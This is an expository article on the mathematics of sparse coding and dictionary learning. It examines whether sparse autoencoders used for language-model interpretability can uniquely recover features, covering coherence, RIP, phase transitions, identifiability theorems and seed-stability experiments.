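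This guarantee is nearly useless in practice. Computing the spark requires searching through sets of atoms, which is at least as hard as finding the sparsest code. The spark also doesn't measure how close atoms are to being dependent. Two atoms that point one degree apart count as independent, even though a tiny error in the signal can swap one for the other in the code. A single duplicated atom lowers the spark to 2, which removes the guarantee for the whole dictionary, even for signals that don't use the duplicated atom.

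### Coherence and the Welch bound

Mutual coherence, written μ, is the largest absolute inner product between two different unit-length atoms. In the three-atom dictionary, μ is 0.8, the absolute inner product of a₁ and a₃. One matrix multiplication gives the inner products of all pairs, so μ is easy to compute even for a dictionary of 4,096 atoms, which has about 8.4 million pairs.

Low coherence forces the spark to be high. Suppose s atoms form a zero combination, and look at the atom with the largest coefficient. The other s − 1 atoms have to cancel it, and each can cancel at most a fraction μ of it. So (s − 1)μ must be at least 1, which means that the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. Combined with the result about half the spark, this makes a code unique whenever

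k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

Bruckstein and colleagues add that when the atoms have low coherence, a sufficiently sparse code also has the smallest L1 norm, so standard optimisation software can find it. Some simple greedy methods can find it too.

How low can the coherence be? In an overcomplete dictionary it can't be zero, because the atoms cannot all be at right angles. The Welch bound gives the minimum for m unit-length atoms in d dimensions:

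μ ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1)))

For 768 dimensions and 4,096 atoms, this is √(3,328/3,144,960), or about 0.033. The uniqueness condition becomes k < 15.9, so coherence can guarantee a unique code for at most 15 active atoms, whereas SAEs of this size often use about 40.

Adding atoms to the dictionary doesn't strengthen the coherence guarantee. As the number of atoms m grows, the Welch bound approaches 1/√d, so the guarantee for a very large dictionary can't cover signals that use many more than √d/2 atoms.

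Fifteen is also optimistic, because it assumes the best possible arrangement of atoms. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) note in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* that simple random constructions miss the ideal by a factor that grows like the square root of a logarithm. For 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest pair typically has an inner product of about 0.19, and the guarantee covers at most three active atoms. A trained dictionary may well be worse. If just two atoms, say one for Korean news and one for Korean recipes, have an inner product of 0.5, the guarantee covers only codes with a single active atom.

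Recovery may still succeed at 16 atoms. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the limits of a proof based on coherence do not apply to every recovery method.

### What non-negative codes change

The theory so far allows coefficients of either sign, but a ReLU encoder produces only non-negative coefficients, which rules out some alternative codes. For example, the signal (1, 0) equals both a₁ and 1.25a₃ − 0.75a₂, but the second code is ruled out because it has a negative coefficient, leaving only a₁. The restriction rules out neither of the codes given above for the signal (1, 1), since both are already non-negative.

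*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a larger benefit. It represents red, green and blue by three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The spark is 3, so if negative amounts were allowed, only a pure colour would be sure to have a unique code. The three vectors cancel only when combined in equal amounts, so a dark red with one third red and no green or blue lands on the same point as a salmon with full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue.

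If we now allow only non-negative mixtures of at most two colours, each point has only one permitted code. Adding the same amount of all three colours to that code would make every colour present, and subtracting it would make a missing colour negative. The guarantee of a unique code therefore covers up to two active atoms instead of one.

The examples differ in the signs of the coefficients in the zero combination. When all the coefficients have the same sign, as with the colours, replacing some vectors with others requires negative amounts, which aren't allowed. In 0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂ − a₃ the signs differ, so a code can replace 0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂ with a₃ and stay non-negative. Knowing that an SAE's codes are non-negative therefore helps, but how much depends on its dictionary.

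### The restricted isometry property

Bounds based on coherence are pessimistic because they use the worst pair's overlap for every pair of atoms and add the overlaps as if they all had the same sign. Suppose 40 atoms are active with coefficients of 1, and every overlap is at the Welch minimum of 0.033. The interference on an inactive atom could total 40 × 0.033, or 1.3, which is more than an active atom's coefficient of 1. But if the overlaps have random signs, most of them cancel, and the total is typically about √40 × 0.033, or 0.2.

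To benefit from this cancellation, one has to look at whole sets of atoms instead of pairs. Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao introduced a condition that does so, the restricted isometry property (RIP), in *Decoding by Linear Programming* (2005). In the form given by Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, a dictionary has the RIP of order s with constant δ if every code z with at most s non-zero coefficients satisfies

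(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

In other words, multiplying a sparse code by the dictionary nearly preserves the code's length. For s = 2 and unit-length atoms, the smallest possible δ equals the coherence. For larger s, it depends on the combined effect of many atoms.

If the dictionary has the RIP of order 2k with δ below 1, a signal has at most one code with k atoms. Two different codes with k atoms each differ in at most 2k places, and the RIP ensures that the dictionary does not map that difference to zero, so the codes produce different signals.

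A stricter condition also covers noisy signals. Candès proved in 2008 that if the constant of order 2k is below √2 − 1, about 0.41, then L1 minimisation recovers every code with k atoms exactly from a clean signal (recounted in Vompa, 2026, *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*). If the signal is noisy, the error in the recovered code is proportional to the noise. This error may be large for SAEs, because up to about a third of the variance in the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues could count as noise.

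Random dictionaries have the RIP with high probability once d exceeds some constant times k log(m/k). RIP guarantees can therefore cover a number of active atoms almost proportional to d, while coherence guarantees only reach about √d. At the size of a small SAE, though, the constant cancels this advantage. In a random dictionary with 768 dimensions, a typical set of 80 atoms already stretches the squared length of some codes by about 75%. Candès's theorem covers codes with 40 active atoms only if the stretch stays below about 41% for every set of 80, so it does not apply here.

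Nobody can check the condition directly either. For k = 40, one would have to examine every set of 80 atoms out of 4,096, and the number of such sets has 170 digits. Researchers can estimate the constant for a real SAE by sampling sets, which can show that the RIP fails but can't prove that it holds. For random dictionaries, a proof can replace the check. That proof doesn't cover trained dictionaries, which aren't random, so interpretability theorists tend to assume the properties they need. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), for example, assumes a "well-behaved" dictionary in its formal version of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store features as directions that add up.

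### Phase transitions

*Thresholds for the Recovery of Sparse Solutions via L1 Minimization* (Donoho and Tanner, 2006) calculates how many active atoms, k, a code can have for L1 minimisation to recover it when the dictionary is random. In large dictionaries, L1 minimisation finds the sparsest code with overwhelming probability when k is below a threshold, and fails when k is above it. This abrupt change is a phase transition, and its position depends only on the ratio of dimensions to atoms.

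They calculated separate thresholds for recovering every code and for recovering the vast majority of codes. The three-atom dictionary illustrates the difference. L1 minimisation returns the right code for every positive mixture of a₁ and a₃ or of a₂ and a₃, but the wrong code for every positive mixture of a₁ and a₂. With positive coefficients, it therefore succeeds for most pairs but not all. If coefficients can have either sign, it succeeds for only six of the twelve combinations of pairs and signs.

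Interpolating between the values that Donoho and Tanner list gives these limits for a random dictionary with 768 dimensions and 4,096 atoms:

| Coefficients | Active atoms if every code must be recoverable | Active atoms if most codes must be recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Either sign | About 45 | About 180 |
| Non-negative | About 58 | About 240 |

Forty active atoms is within all four limits. Under these ideal conditions, the codes are unique and standard software can find them, even though coherence-based guarantees could cover at most 15 active atoms.

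The limits that hold for most codes also agree with experiments. Donoho and Tanner ran 50 random trials at each of 1,600 combinations of dimensions and sparsity, with 200 atoms, and the success rate fell steeply where the theory predicted. They could not test the limits that hold for every code this way, and thought checking them would probably be NP-hard.

The table may not apply to an SAE, because it assumes a random dictionary and signals that are exact sums of atoms. "Most codes" also means most codes with a randomly chosen support, but the features active in real text are not a random selection. A Korean recipe, for example, activates related features, whose atoms may well be similar. The combinations that occur in real text could therefore be exceptions to "most codes" far more often than random combinations are.

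When a dictionary has vastly more atoms than dimensions, the threshold for most codes takes a simple form:

k ≈ d/(2 ln(m/d))

Recovery then requires about 2 ln(m/d) dimensions per active atom, so doubling the number of available atoms adds only about 1.4 dimensions for each active one. Recovering every code requires roughly e (about 2.7) times as many dimensions.

This is the same k log(m/k) scaling that the RIP gives for random dictionaries. Intuitively, the signal must contain enough information to identify which k of the m atoms are active, and specifying k items from a much longer list takes roughly k log(m/k) bits.

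### What a single matrix can read

L1 minimisation solves a new problem for every signal, whereas a linear probe, which researchers train to detect a feature, takes one fixed weighted sum of the activations. Elhage and colleagues had argued that features stored as directions are "linearly accessible", so that a neuron in the next layer can pick one out in a single step. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) treat linear accessibility as a separate assumption. They ask how many dimensions a layer needs for one fixed matrix to read every feature with an error below ε, whenever at most k features are active and no coefficient exceeds 1 in absolute value.

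Their answer is roughly k² dimensions, up to logarithmic factors. Random atoms achieve this. In about k² log(m)/ε² dimensions, their coherence falls below ε/k, so the total interference from k features is less than ε.

It was harder to show that no other design does much better. The readout vector for a feature need not point in the same direction as its atom. Garg and colleagues construct a case where the readout works even though each readout vector is almost at right angles to its own atom. A readout works as long as each readout vector has little overlap with the atoms of other features.

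These overlaps form an m × m table whose entries must be close to 1 on the diagonal and close to 0 elsewhere. Because the signal has only d dimensions, the table has rank at most d. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that a table of such low rank must have some sizeable entries off the diagonal. Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every large group of features and show that, if d is too small, some feature has at least 2k others that interfere with it noticeably. At least k of those push the error in the same direction, and when they are all active the error exceeds ε. The minimum d is therefore of order (k²/log k) log(m/k), and adding a bias and an activation function doesn't change the scaling.

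Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the gap with a million features, 100 of them active at once. The formula for nonlinear recovery, k ln(m/k), gives about 920 dimensions, while the formula for linear readout gives about 20,000. By these formulas, a typical layer with 4,096 dimensions has more than enough for nonlinear recovery but too few for a single matrix to read all the features.

Both figures omit the constants in front of the formulas, which makes a moderate difference for nonlinear recovery. Donoho and Tanner's thresholds, which include the constants, give about 1,300 dimensions to recover most codes and around 3,000 to recover all of them, both still below 4,096.

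The figure of 20,000 is less certain. The lower bound of Garg and colleagues applies only if ε is above √5 · k^1.5/√m, which is about 2.2 in this example. The coefficients are at most 1, so a readout with an error that large would be useless, and the theorem doesn't formally cover the example. They were mainly interested in cases where k is about as small as log m, such as 14 active features out of a million. In that case the theorem covers errors above about 0.12, and the same formulas give roughly 160 dimensions against 830, a gap of about fivefold instead of twentyfold.

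The quadratic cost also comes from insisting on the worst case, where a single matrix must cope with every combination of active features, including the ones whose interference all adds up. Vompa considers a random dictionary and any one fixed set of active features. If there is no noise, the readout then succeeds with probability at least 1 − p once d reaches

2k ln(2m/p)/ε²

The number of dimensions required no longer grows with k², and its scaling is now close to that of L1 minimisation. But the constants matter here too. For a million features with 100 active, an error below 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 15,000 dimensions, more than ten times what L1 minimisation needs for most codes.

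### Adding a ReLU

The ReLU in a standard SAE encoder can remove some of this interference. Shi and colleagues give a small example in which two on-off features share one dimension and point in opposite directions. The best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rarely they occur. Using one ReLU for each direction recovers both features unless they are active together, because then they cancel and the signal is zero. This almost never happens if the features are rare and independent.

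Ivanitskiy and colleagues study the same mechanism in large dictionaries. Their features are either on or off, so z consists of zeros and ones, and the decoder computes ReLU(DᵀDz + b). They ask when the decoder's output has exactly the same support as z.

For a dictionary of m evenly spread atoms in d dimensions with low coherence, the decoder can usually identify up to the order of d/log m active features if each feature is on at random, independently of the others. The bias subtracts the average interference, and the remaining random variation is usually too small to turn a feature on or off by mistake. If the decoder must work for every possible combination of active features, the limit drops to the order of √d.

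For dictionaries whose atoms all overlap equally, at exactly the Welch minimum, they find this decoder's exact worst-case limit. With 768 dimensions and 4,096 atoms, the limit would be 15 active features, and some combination of 16 would produce the wrong support whatever the bias. The coherence guarantee for L1 minimisation is also 15, but that is only the most that one method of proof can establish, and Donoho and Tanner's thresholds go well beyond it.

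The result for random supports, though usually less restrictive, is of little use for an SAE of this size. With its constants included, the theorem guarantees a 95% chance of success only for up to about four active features on average. That is fewer than the worst-case limit, so the proof must be very conservative here.

When 40 features are active in a random dictionary with 768 dimensions, the interference on an inactive atom has a standard deviation of roughly √(40/768), or about 0.23. A threshold of 0.5, halfway between off and on, would let through nearly 60 of the 4,056 inactive atoms and almost all of the 40 active ones. More than half of the reported features would be false, although L1 minimisation could recover nearly every such code exactly. A trained encoder might do better, because its weights can take any values and it can learn which features tend to occur together.

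## When can the dictionary be learned from data alone?

The results so far assume that the dictionary is known. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to learn its dictionary from the same activations it is meant to explain, so errors in the dictionary can go unnoticed if the codes compensate for them.

If N signals are the columns of a table X and their codes are the columns of a table Z, the model is X = DZ. Of these three tables, we have only X.

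### What no amount of data can settle

For any invertible matrix M,

DZ = (DM)(M⁻¹Z)

so the dictionary DM reconstructs the signals exactly as well as D does. Good reconstruction is therefore almost no evidence about the atoms. Sparsity narrows the choice, because for most M the new codes M⁻¹Z have many more non-zero entries than Z.

One can reorder the atoms, lengthen an atom while shrinking its coefficients, or flip the signs of an atom and its coefficients without changing the number of non-zero coefficients. Fixing the length of the atoms removes the ambiguity in scale, and allowing only non-negative coefficients removes the ambiguity in sign. The order stays arbitrary, so latent 512 in one SAE may be latent 3,007 in another, and comparing two SAEs requires matching their latents first. A dictionary is identifiable if order, scale and sign are its only ambiguities.

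### Uniqueness with unlimited data

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that sparse signals can determine a dictionary completely. The simplest case is k = 1, where every signal is a multiple of one atom. In that case, m signals, one for each atom, are enough to determine a dictionary of m atoms. The signals lie along m different lines, so any other dictionary of m atoms that fits them must have exactly one atom along each line.

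With k = 2, each signal lies in the plane spanned by its two atoms. Signals that mix the Korean and recipe atoms lie in one plane, and signals that mix the Korean and news atoms lie in another. The two planes meet only along the line through the Korean atom.

The general theorem assumes that the spark of D is above 2k, so no two codes with k atoms give the same signal. Draw k + 1 signals with random coefficients from every possible support of k atoms. With probability 1, any dictionary D′ of m atoms that reproduces all these signals with codes of at most k atoms satisfies

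D = D′PΛ

where P reorders the atoms and Λ rescales them or flips their signs. The theorem puts no conditions on D′ or on the algorithm that found it. Anything that reconstructs these signals perfectly at the right sparsity has found the right atoms.

For 4,096 atoms with 40 active in each signal, the theorem requires about 10⁹⁸ signals, far more than the 8 billion Bricken and colleagues trained on. But Hillar and Sommer note that experiments succeed with far less data than their bounds require.

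Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, made the result more realistic in three ways. They allowed noise and showed that the error in the learned atoms is at most proportional to it. They required only about as many different supports as there are atoms, although each support must still appear an extremely large number of times. They also allowed the learned dictionary to have more atoms than the true one.

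That last extension matters because nobody knows how many features a language model has. In one construction, each atom appears in k supports, and each surplus atom in the learned dictionary can reduce the number of true atoms it is guaranteed to contain by k − 1. With 4,096 true atoms and k = 40, a learned dictionary of 4,100 atoms is guaranteed to contain at least 3,940 of the true ones, but a dictionary of 4,202 atoms is not guaranteed to contain any.

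Their condition on the supports is also instructive. For every atom, no other atom may appear in all the supports that contain it. Nested features break this rule. Suppose a language model has an atom K for Korean and an atom r for Korean recipes, and r is never active without K. Then

aK + br = (a − b)K + b(K + r)

If we replace the atom r with K + r, the new dictionary still represents every signal with no more atoms than before, so we can't tell from the activations which of the two dictionaries the network uses.

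Hillar and Sommer also warn against judging a dictionary by how it looks. When researchers compressed image patches with a random matrix and learned a dictionary from the compressed data, the atoms looked like noise. The codes were still right, and correlating them with the original patches recovered the familiar edge-like atoms.

### Finding the dictionary in reasonable time

Uniqueness is of little practical use if finding the dictionary takes too long. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) gives an efficient algorithm for recovering complete dictionaries, which have as many atoms as dimensions (m = d).

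They looked at the rows of Z instead of its columns. Each row lists the coefficients of one atom across all signals. Suppose one atom has the row (2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and another has (0, 3, 0, 0, 1, 0). Any mixture that uses both has four non-zero entries, twice as many as either row. When D is invertible, the rows of X are mixtures of the rows of Z, and vice versa. So the sparsest mixtures of the rows of X should be the rows of Z.

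Spielman and colleagues proved that if each coefficient is non-zero at random, independently of the others, the dictionary can be learned from data alone with high probability once the number of signals exceeds a constant times d log d, where d is the number of atoms. This number can't be lowered much, because when the codes are very sparse, it takes about that many signals for every atom to appear at least once.

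Their algorithm, ER-SpUD, replaces the count of non-zero entries with an L1 norm:

minimise ‖wᵀX‖₁ subject to rᵀw = 1

Here w contains the weights of the mixture, and r is one of the signals or the sum of two. The constraint rules out w = 0, and each choice of r steers the search towards one row of Z. The algorithm provably succeeds with up to about √d active atoms per signal and fails beyond about √(d log d). The original proof required about d² log² d signals, but *An improved analysis of the ER-SpUD dictionary learning algorithm* (2016) shows that a slight variant of the algorithm needs only about d log d.

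In their simulations, with 10 to 60 dimensions, K-SVD and another popular method sometimes converged to wrong dictionaries even when the codes were quite sparse and the researchers kept each method's best result from five random starts.

In *Dictionary Identification*, Gribonval and Schnass (2009) studied the objective rather than the algorithm. They asked whether the true dictionary is a local minimum of ‖Z‖₁ over all dictionaries D of unit-length atoms and all codes Z with DZ = X, meaning that every small change makes the objective worse. For complete dictionaries, they proved that it is, with high probability, given about d log d signals and atoms that don't overlap too much. The result holds even if some of the signals are dense.

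Their overlap condition uses the square root of the sum of an atom's squared inner products with all the other atoms. With plenty of data, this value must stay below 1 − p, where p is the probability that a coefficient is non-zero. For 40 active atoms out of 768, the limit is 0.95. A random basis in 768 dimensions has a value of about 1, slightly above the limit. *Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning* (Wu and Yu, 2015) later gave a condition that is sufficient and almost necessary. It allows on the order of 1/μ² active atoms, or roughly 100 for a coherence μ of 0.1.

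A local minimum helps an algorithm only if the algorithm starts near it. Gribonval and Schnass found no false minima in most of their two-dimensional experiments, but they had no proof for higher dimensions and left the question open for overcomplete dictionaries.

Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, dealt with the overcomplete case. Alternating methods such as K-SVD are circular, because they need the atoms to find the codes and the codes to find the atoms. Arora and colleagues got around this by comparing signals with one another:

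1. Take the inner product of two signals. If they share no atom and the atoms are incoherent, it is close to zero, so a large value means that they share one.
2. Link every pair of signals with a large inner product, and search the resulting network for groups in which all the signals contain the same atom. A signal with k atoms belongs to k groups.
3. In each group, find the direction in which the signals vary most. This is a rough estimate of the shared atom.
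4. Improve the estimates by alternating between codes and atoms, which is now safe because the starting point is good.

The proof covers up to about 1/(μ log d) active atoms, times a small constant, and never more than about √m. For a small SAE with 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, μ is about 0.19 and 1/(μ log d) is about 0.8, so the limit is below one active atom. *More Algorithms for Provable Dictionary Learning* (Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2014) raised the limit almost to d, but the running time of its algorithm grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.

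### Do language models meet the conditions?

The theorems differ in detail but ask for much the same things.

| Condition | Typical requirement | Is it plausible for model activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse codes | Up to about √d active atoms, or 28 for d = 768 | Unclear. SAEs of this size often use 40, and nobody knows the true number |
| Varied supports | Atoms occur in many combinations, often almost independently | Not for nested features such as Korean and Korean recipes |
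| Incoherent atoms | Small inner products between all pairs | Doubtful, since related features may well have similar directions |
| Enough signals | From d log d to about mk² log m, or 55 million before constants | Yes, except for the theorems that need every support |
| Low noise | None, or small and unrelated to the atoms | Doubtful. SAEs often leave a sizeable part of the activation unexplained |
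| Clear coefficients | Zero on average, and never close to zero when active | No for standard SAEs, whose coefficients are never negative |

Of these conditions, only the one on the amount of data is clearly met. Recovery may still succeed when a condition isn't met, because most of them are sufficient rather than necessary. But none of these theorems justifies inferring from a low training loss that an SAE has found the network's own features.

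If only one dictionary fits the data and training finds it, two SAEs trained on the same activations must learn the same dictionary, and we can check whether they do.

### Two runs, two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran this check in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random seed for the initial weights differed.

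They used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one matching of latents with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder weights and once for the atoms. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Two random directions in 768 dimensions essentially never reach a similarity of 0.7, so the shared latents can't be a coincidence. Some latents without a counterpart were also interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. On average, though, latents that appeared in more runs had better descriptions.

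Even with nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight SAEs. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and larger values of k reduced it. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to decompose activation space rather than a list of the features the model uses.

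According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026), Song and colleagues (2025) also matched atoms by cosine similarity but argued that TopK SAEs are stable. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the average similarity can be high even when many atoms fall below a matching threshold. If two thirds of the atoms match at 0.95 and the rest at 0.5, the average is 0.8, even though a third of the dictionary has changed.

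Fel and colleagues (2025) tried to make SAEs more stable with the archetypal SAE, which requires every atom to lie in the convex hull of the data, that is, to be a weighted average of activations. Nelson and colleagues report that this improved stability by the same cosine measure. The restriction leaves fewer dictionaries to choose from, so we should expect some gain in agreement even if it excludes the true atoms. It might exclude the direction r for Korean recipes, for example. If r never occurs without K, every average of activations that contains r also contains K.

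### The same atoms, different codes

Nelson and colleagues added a second test. Two SAEs can have nearly the same atoms and still use them differently, so they defined an SAE as nearly identifiable only if independent runs agree on both:

‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D and ‖z − Πz′‖ ≤ ε_z

Here Π reorders the latents and may flip their signs.

Their impossibility theorem shows that two encoders can share a dictionary and still disagree about which atoms are active. There is a dictionary of unit-length atoms such that, for every continuous encoder that uses all the atoms, another continuous encoder reconstructs the data equally well but has different supports (sets of active atoms) on a non-negligible share of inputs. A simple illustration is a dictionary that contains the same atom twice, where one encoder can use the first copy wherever the other uses the second. The theorem establishes only that such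 dictionaries exist, so experiments are needed to determine whether SAEs learn them.

They also weakened the restricted isometry property (RIP) into a condition that researchers can measure. Their approximate RIP covers only combinations of atoms that occur in the data. For any two inputs and any code that uses only atoms active in at least one of them, multiplying the code by the dictionary may change its squared length by at most a fraction δ. If two SAEs satisfy this condition, reconstruct almost every input with an error of at most ε, and produce codes with sufficiently varied supports and coefficients, then their dictionaries and codes nearly agree, and the disagreement shrinks to zero as ε does.

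To measure the condition, Nelson and colleagues compute how far the eigenvalues λ of the table of inner products between atoms in S stray from 1:

R(S) = average of (λ − 1)²

This equals the sum of an atom's squared inner products with the other atoms in S, averaged over the atoms. For 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, it is about 79/768, or 0.10. The TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M scored 0.18, so by this measure, atoms that the encoder tends to select together overlap nearly twice as much as random ones. Adding R to the training loss lowered the score to 0.11.

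R is an average, but the theorem depends on the worst case, δ, which is about 0.75 even for random atoms with an R of 0.10. ε isn't close to zero either. The squared error on Pythia was 0.15 to 0.18 for activations of length 1, and the theorem doesn't specify how much disagreement an error of that size allows. The theorem explains what would make SAEs stable, but it can't be used to show that any of the SAEs Nelson and colleagues trained are stable.

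They compared four designs:

- TopK is the standard version with non-negative coefficients.
- AbsTopK keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values, so they can be negative.
- iSAE is AbsTopK with R added to the loss.
- iSAE-ME also has a multistep encoder, which revises its code five times.

Each step of the multistep encoder computes

z_new = AbsTopK(V z_old + W(x − c))

starting from z = 0. The learned matrix V lets active latents raise or lower one another, which a one-pass encoder can't do.

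All the SAEs had 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, with k = 40. The artificial data came from known atoms, either spread at random or clustered. The real activations came from Pythia-160M and from DINOv2, a vision model. In each cell below, the first number is the average cosine similarity between matched atoms from different runs. The second is the support overlap, which is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

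| Design | Random atoms | Clustered atoms | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 / 0.11 | 0.63 / 0.15 | 0.81 / 0.40 | 0.84 / 0.52 |
| AbsTopK | 0.94 / 0.49 | 0.80 / 0.39 | 0.87 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.52 |
| iSAE | 0.93 / 0.49 | 0.84 / 0.50 | 0.86 / 0.53 | 0.85 / 0.59 |
| iSAE-ME | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.38 | 0.81 / 0.36 |

For TopK on Pythia-160M, the atoms match at 0.81 but the supports overlap by only 0.40. With 40 active latents in each run, about 23 are shared and 17 in each run are not, so the list of active latents for a sentence would differ noticeably between seeds.

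On artificial data, the multistep encoder almost solves the problem. TopK scores poorly on this data partly because of how the test is designed. The true coefficients can be positive or negative, so a TopK SAE would need two opposite atoms for every true one, or 8,192 in all, but it had only 4,096.

On real activations, the multistep encoder had the lowest reconstruction error of the four designs but the least stable codes. Nelson and colleagues attribute the instability to the optimisation. Real activations may instead have many sparse codes of similar quality, and a more flexible encoder can produce more of them. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. Replacing the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a classical solver, didn't help the TopK dictionaries on Pythia either, and the supports then overlapped by 0.35.

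AbsTopK was the most stable design on Pythia, but its stability had no clear practical benefit. On a test of how well single latents pick out known concepts, all four designs scored between 0.906 and 0.909. On a test of removing spurious correlations from a classifier, the ordinary TopK SAE did best.

### Why training can settle on the wrong dictionary

Paulo and Belrose put the disagreement between seeds down to the many local optima of the training loss. Recent theory describes some of them.

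*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) gives an example with two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), that never occur together. The SAE has two latents and can use only one at a time. In the example, latent 1 responds to both features with a value of 1 and has the decoder column (½, ½), while latent 2 never fires. Each feature is then reconstructed with a squared error of ½. Changing the decoder doesn't reduce the error, because (½, ½) is already the best compromise between the two features. Nor does changing the encoder slightly, because latent 1 is still the one that fires. Using one latent for each feature would reconstruct both perfectly, but small changes to one layer at a time don't lead to that solution.

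Tang and colleagues prove that it is common to find points where neither the encoder nor the decoder can improve alone without changing which latents respond to which features. Such a point exists for every way of dividing the features into groups, provided that at least one group has several members and some encoder can produce the grouping. Changing the encoder and decoder together, as gradient descent does, may still reduce the loss, so the theorem doesn't prove that training gets stuck. The theorem also relies on an approximate loss that ignores features occurring together, which they justify only when at most one feature is active on average.

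They also show that a loss of zero doesn't prove success, because when there are more latents than features, some solutions reconstruct everything without recovering a single feature. Training doesn't necessarily reach such a solution. On artificial data with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, a TopK SAE recovered 85% of the features with a cosine similarity above 0.95. A ReLU SAE recovered none, and its best matches averaged 0.21, compared with about 0.15 for 16,000 random directions. ReLU SAEs agreed more between seeds in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, but here the ReLU SAE was far worse at finding known features, though a badly chosen penalty could also explain its low score.

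Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, derived a formula for the optimal SAE and found that this SAE fully recovers the true features only if they are extremely sparse, and that features may otherwise shrink or vanish. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, adds that the inner products between features must not be positive. This is very restrictive, because a space with d dimensions has room for only 2d such directions. In 768 dimensions that is 1,536, well short of 4,096.

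Dorrell assumed nothing about where the data came from and studied what properties any optimal dictionary must have under the standard objective with an L1 penalty and non-negative codes. One result is that an optimal dictionary cannot contain a latent that fires only when one particular other latent is active. This rules out, for example, a latent for Korean recipes that fires only alongside a latent for Korean.

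In the earlier example, if K and r have length 1 and are at right angles, the code aK + br has an L1 penalty of a + b. Replacing r with an atom of length 1 along K + r lowers the penalty to about a + 0.41b, as long as a is at least b. The wrong dictionary therefore has a lower objective value than the right one, so finding a better minimum would not help.

Dorrell's rule held for all 14 million pairs of latents he checked in an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, but it failed on computer code and on French and German text, which differed from the SAE's training data. The absence of nested latents in a trained SAE is therefore not evidence that the network lacks nested features.

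With enough atoms, the objective no longer favors splitting signals into parts. In the previous section, the smallest L1 norm of any code for the signal (1, 1) was 1.5. Adding a single atom that points straight at the signal lowers this to 1.41. Dorrell shows that if the dictionary can be arbitrarily large, giving every data point its own atom is a global optimum. SAEs have far fewer atoms than training examples, so they can't do this.

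### Agreement is not truth

A dictionary made up of the data points themselves would pass any stability test, since every run could return the same points, but it would explain nothing. Principal component analysis also gives the same components each time, up to sign, yet it misses the edges in photographs. Two SAEs trained with different seeds still share their data, architecture, penalty and sparsity level, so any bias from these will appear in both.

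Disagreement is more informative, but it can also occur when neither SAE is wrong. Nelson and colleagues argue that if two SAEs find different mechanisms, they can't both be right. That holds if each SAE is meant to describe the whole layer. But if the network has more features than the SAE has latents, two runs could find different subsets of the true features. This would fit the interpretable latents that Paulo and Belrose found in only one run. Larger dictionaries should then agree more, but in Paulo and Belrose's experiments they agreed less.

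Before drawing conclusions from a single latent, it is worth checking whether it depends on the random seed. A researcher who finds a latent for Korean can train a second SAE with a different seed and see whether it has a matching latent that fires on the same tokens. If it doesn't, the original latent is a poor basis for claims about how the network works. If it does, the seed is unlikely to explain the latent, but the training objective, which both SAEs share, is still a likely explanation.

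## Can a one-pass encoder find the right code?

Even with the right dictionary, the one-pass encoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can select the wrong atoms. Classical solvers take many steps to find a code, mostly because overlapping atoms compete for the same part of the signal.

### An atom that isn't there

Take four atoms of length 1 in three dimensions:

a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0, 1, 0), a₃ = (0.6, 0.6, 0.529), a₄ = (0, 0, 1)

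Suppose they stand for Korean, recipes, restaurant menus and legal text. The signal is a Korean recipe, a₁ + a₂ = (1, 1, 0).

The signal's inner products with the four atoms are 1, 1, 1.2 and 0. The menu atom has the largest, even though it isn't in the signal, because it overlaps with both of the atoms that are. Together, a₁ and a₂ account for the whole signal, so a code that contains them doesn't need the menu atom. Statisticians call this effect explaining away. Inner products don't capture it because each one compares the signal with a single atom.

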